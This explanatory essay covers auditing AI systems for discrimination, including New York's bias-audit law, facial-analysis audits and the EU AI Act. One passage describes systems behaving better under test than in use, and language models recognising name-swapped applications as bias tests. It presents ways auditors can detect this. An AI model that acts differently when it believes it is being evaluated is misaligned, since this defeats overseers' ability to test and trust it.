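An auditor can also work remotely through an interface that runs her tests on the real model and returns only the results. Some results would let her reconstruct the model, so someone has to settle disputes about what she may request. Alternatively, the developer can give her an imitation of the model and data to write her tests on, then run those tests on the real system. This protects personal records well, but she has to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model. Contracts can also require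 confidentiality and prohibit conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to always disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only submit invented applications than if she also had the real outcomes.

### Checking the system in use

A system may behave better under test than in use. An auditor can guard against this by checking records of actual use. After a month has ended, she asks for its case numbers, draws a random sample herself, and requests the stored inputs, scores and decisions for those cases. If she doesn't reveal the month in advance, the office using the system can't prepare for it. This works only if the office keeps such records routinely, so a legal or contractual duty to keep them may matter as much as the right to inspect them.

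She also has to confirm that the version she tests is the one the office uses. If she can see both model files, she can compare their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. If she can't, she can submit the stored inputs again and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the two versions' scores differ in 5% of cases, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch by checking 60 randomly chosen cases.

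A single mismatch proves little with a language model, because its answers can vary even when the input is the same. The auditor can submit the same inputs several times to measure this variation, then check whether the stored answers differ from the new ones more often than the new ones differ from each other. If an outside company supplies the model, she should also ask for the exact dated version recorded in the office's logs.

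Invented applications should look like ordinary ones. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four names and asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the four applications also differed in quality, that share fell to 2%. The auditor can still measure the effect of the names by giving each group equally strong applications across the whole set, but she needs many more requests.

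Live records and paired tests also work well together. Suppose the records show that a recruitment system invited 30% of men and 24% of women. The men may have had more experience, so the auditor copies the women's applications, changes only the names and pronouns, and runs the copies through the confirmed version. If their rate rises to 30%, the system is responding to gender. If it stays at 24%, she has to look for the cause in the rest of the application, starting with features that may act as proxies for gender, such as career gaps.

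## Do audits change how systems are built and used?

An organisation may leave a system as it is even when an auditor has all the access she needs, finds a serious fault and reports it clearly. If it does change the system, the audit may not be the reason. Journalists may have reported the same fault, or the supplier may already have had a new version ready.

The timing of a change is sometimes convincing evidence that an audit caused it. The Dutch probation service used the wrong formulas in OxRec for seven years and corrected them in 2025, the year inspectors examined the tool. The audit's effect is less clear in the student-grant case, because the Dutch government apologised two months before the auditors had figures on students' origins.

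To measure the effect of audits, researchers usually need to compare audited systems with similar unaudited ones. Suppose an audit office examines the ten fraud models with the highest error rates, and their average error rate falls from 20% to 16% over the next year. If the average for the next ten models, which nobody audited, fell from 18% to 15% in the same year, most of the improvement would probably have happened without the audits.

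### New York City's bias-audit law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

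The required calculations are simple. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. The city calls the result the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

In the city's example, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.98. Selection rates differ more when the groups combine sex and race. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%) and 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may also exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do.

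If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 70 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the selected candidates can do the job. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 meets the audit requirement and may keep using the tool. The employer could still face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

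Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. The city's rules cover an employer that relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first gives the score a weight of 40% and experience and education 30% each, while the second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, and a job applicant has no way of knowing which employer that is.

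### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for information about 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may differ.

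The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs or posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted by email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many break the law.

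One employer replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That is an effect of the law, but it doesn't show that the city's candidates were treated more fairly, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who make the decisions instead.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the four-fifths limit of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below this limit, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can save an employer money, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs more.

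Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The 2.3% reported in *Null Compliance* is a share of individual ratios rather than whole audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if each independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

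Missing data is the bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of white applicants, a ratio of 1.0. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the tool would have selected between 50 and 100 of 150 Black applicants, and the ratio would be between 0.67 and 1.33. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they instead assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

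Some audits contained no information about the tool. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores will usually make a tool look fair, even if it discriminates against real applicants.

These audits can't show whether hiring has become fairer. Nobody published comparable figures from before the law, and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Even when the researchers had both reports, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed or only because different people had applied.

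### An audit of the enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

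*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so the department checked companies that had at least tried to comply and could not have found an employer that used a tool but published nothing.

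Hoodline (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period. The number may be low because complaints did not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, it sent 75% of them to the wrong place and told one caller to complain to the employer. Many applicants also wouldn't know that a tool had rejected them.

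Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's head at the time, had told the city council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). After the Comptroller's review, the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews of bias audits, but declined to study why so few people complain or to look for violations before receiving a complaint. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though DCI, which published their article, sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

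The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reported in November that the department had since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its priorities. These changes make enforcement more likely, but they aren't yet evidence that employers have changed their tools. Hoodline also reports a bill to create a city office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

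Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices to applicants and employees but no bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may consider an employer's own bias tests as evidence, which gives employers some reason to run them.

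### Naming the companies

The best-known evidence that an audit can change a product comes from an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. All three misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the results in early 2018 and named the companies.

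For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

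The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions within seven months, and in 2018 all three did better than the two it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos. The study suggests that naming companies makes them improve faster. It doesn't quite prove this, though people often cite it as proof, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 60% then, it would have improved by almost as many percentage points as Megvii.

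The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. The named companies knew what kind of photographs their systems had failed on, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. Still, Microsoft's error rate fell by more than 90% soon after a public embarrassment, so the audit plausibly had at least some effect.

The New York law lacks several features of this audit. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies themselves, tested every product on the same photographs and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. They also named the companies that could fix the software. New York instead puts the duty on employers, most of whom rent their tools from a supplier and can't retrain them. An employer could threaten to change supplier, but it would need audits that allow a fair comparison of the products.

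### Twelve audit offices ask about readiness

Public auditors usually can't fine anyone, so their influence depends on what parliaments and ministries do with their findings. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions, is a large recent example of their work. Twelve members took part: Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's office coordinated the audit, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025, and announced the results on 30 March 2026.

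The offices voted to cover nine topics, including budgets, regulation, information security and staff. They turned these into more than 92 questions, some asking for yes-or-no answers and others for numbers or descriptions. Israel's team then grouped the descriptions under common terms to compare countries. Some offices did not get answers to every question, and the countries differed in what they counted as a national strategy or an AI budget.

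Every country reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside companies for some of its computing. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Many reported that AI had made staff more productive, but they did not consistently monitor their projects and often measured efficiency more than service quality or risks.

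No step of the shared method involved running a model, checking its errors or comparing its results for different groups. A parliament can therefore learn from the audit that its government lacks specialists or guidelines, but not whether a benefits model treats migrants unfairly. EUROSAI concludes that ethics often remains a matter of principles "without consistent, testable assurance".

In December 2024 a Norwegian auditor presented her office's audit of AI in central government to the group. It had found that nobody had analysed whether four systems worked equally well for different people. The twelve offices had already settled their questions by then, but auditors could ask each government for one such analysis in the next joint audit.

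It is too early to know what the parallel audit has changed. A follow-up could count how many governments have since published guidelines or identified their AI spending. The EU's AI Act pushes governments in the same direction, so the follow-up would also need figures from countries that did not take part in the audit to separate its effect from the Act's.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

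The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells a high-risk system or puts it into service. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, also used on toys and electrical goods.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses the system itself, and no outsider has to test it or agree with the result. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, reviews its technical documentation and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

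| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, education, benefits, credit, policing and migration | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as permitted forms of remote facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

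The first two groups were due to comply in August 2026 and the third in August 2027. The amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties, largely because the technical standards were not ready. As a result, nobody can yet measure what the assessments achieve.

Internal control differs from an independent audit mainly because the provider assesses its own system, whereas INTOSAI's definition of an audit separates the auditor from the responsible party. The timing also differs, since the provider assesses the system before use and again only after a substantial change. For example, a supplier might correctly assess a hiring model for office jobs, and a customer might later use it to choose warehouse staff. An auditor who visits the customer could discover this.

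*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that some researchers regard conformity assessments as audits. The term fits assessment by a notified body much better than it fits internal control.

The Act is stronger than New York's law in other ways. It sets requirements for the system itself, whereas New York only requires employers to publish a number. Authorities can demand a provider's documents, order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. Self-assessment may work reasonably well if providers expect somebody to check, but employers in New York had little reason to expect that.

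### Audit-washing

An audit can do harm if it makes a bad system look trustworthy. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies use trivial measures to appear environmentally friendly. If they read that a tool has passed an independent bias audit, rejected applicants may not complain and managers may not investigate further.

Some of the New York audits could have this effect. One auditor reported whether a tool had "passed" various standards, even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.

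Older examples come from privacy audits outside AI. American regulators often require companies that have violated people's privacy to hire an outside assessor. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings over its services. The assessor had compared Google's practices with the company's own goals instead of an external standard.

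An honest audit can also fail to change much. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from two outside experts, whose final report in 2020 was highly critical. Rashad Robinson, who led the civil rights group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook promised to adopt more of them, but not all, and nobody could compel it to adopt them.

These cases show why the usual conditions for a sound audit matter. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls for independent and accredited auditors, public criteria and at least partly published results. The Facebook case shows that someone also needs the power to order corrections.

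The best evidence for making auditors independent comes from pollution audits of factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues report an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Because the factories were selected at random, the new arrangement probably caused both changes.

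New York's rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the supplier, but let the client choose and pay the auditor. A reform like Gujarat's might therefore help, though it would probably change the tools less, because Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and New York has no minimum impact ratio. If a more truthful auditor published a worse ratio, the employer could continue as before.

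### The case for imperfect audits

Few audits meet all these conditions, so waiting for ones that do would leave most systems unexamined. Even a basic audit makes an organisation find its records. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms, six of the organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithms. An agency can fix that quickly, without first resolving disputes about fairness.

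Better records can be hard to interpret, though. When the state Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools, the city's technology office replied that its latest annual list included more tools than any previous one, according to City & State (2026). Agencies may have become better at reporting their tools or simply had more to report.

Imperfect audits also give other people information they can check. Gerchick and colleagues could show how much the missing data mattered only because the law made employers publish the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown. They recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, with old versions kept online. This would cost the city little and let researchers follow a tool from year to year.

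This is a good argument for audits that publish their evidence, including the counts behind each ratio and the source of the data, but a weak one for audits that publish only a verdict. With only a verdict, readers can't tell whether a pass came from careful testing or random numbers.

The city could also test what its enforcement achieves. Suppose the consumer department listed 200 employers that probably use automated hiring tools and chose 100 at random for an inspection. A year later, inspectors would visit all 200, check whether each had a valid audit, and recalculate the impact ratios from the original records. If 60 of the employers inspected the first time had a valid audit and only 20 of the others did, the inspections would almost certainly have increased compliance. Inspectors would use the impact ratios to judge whether the tools had become fairer.
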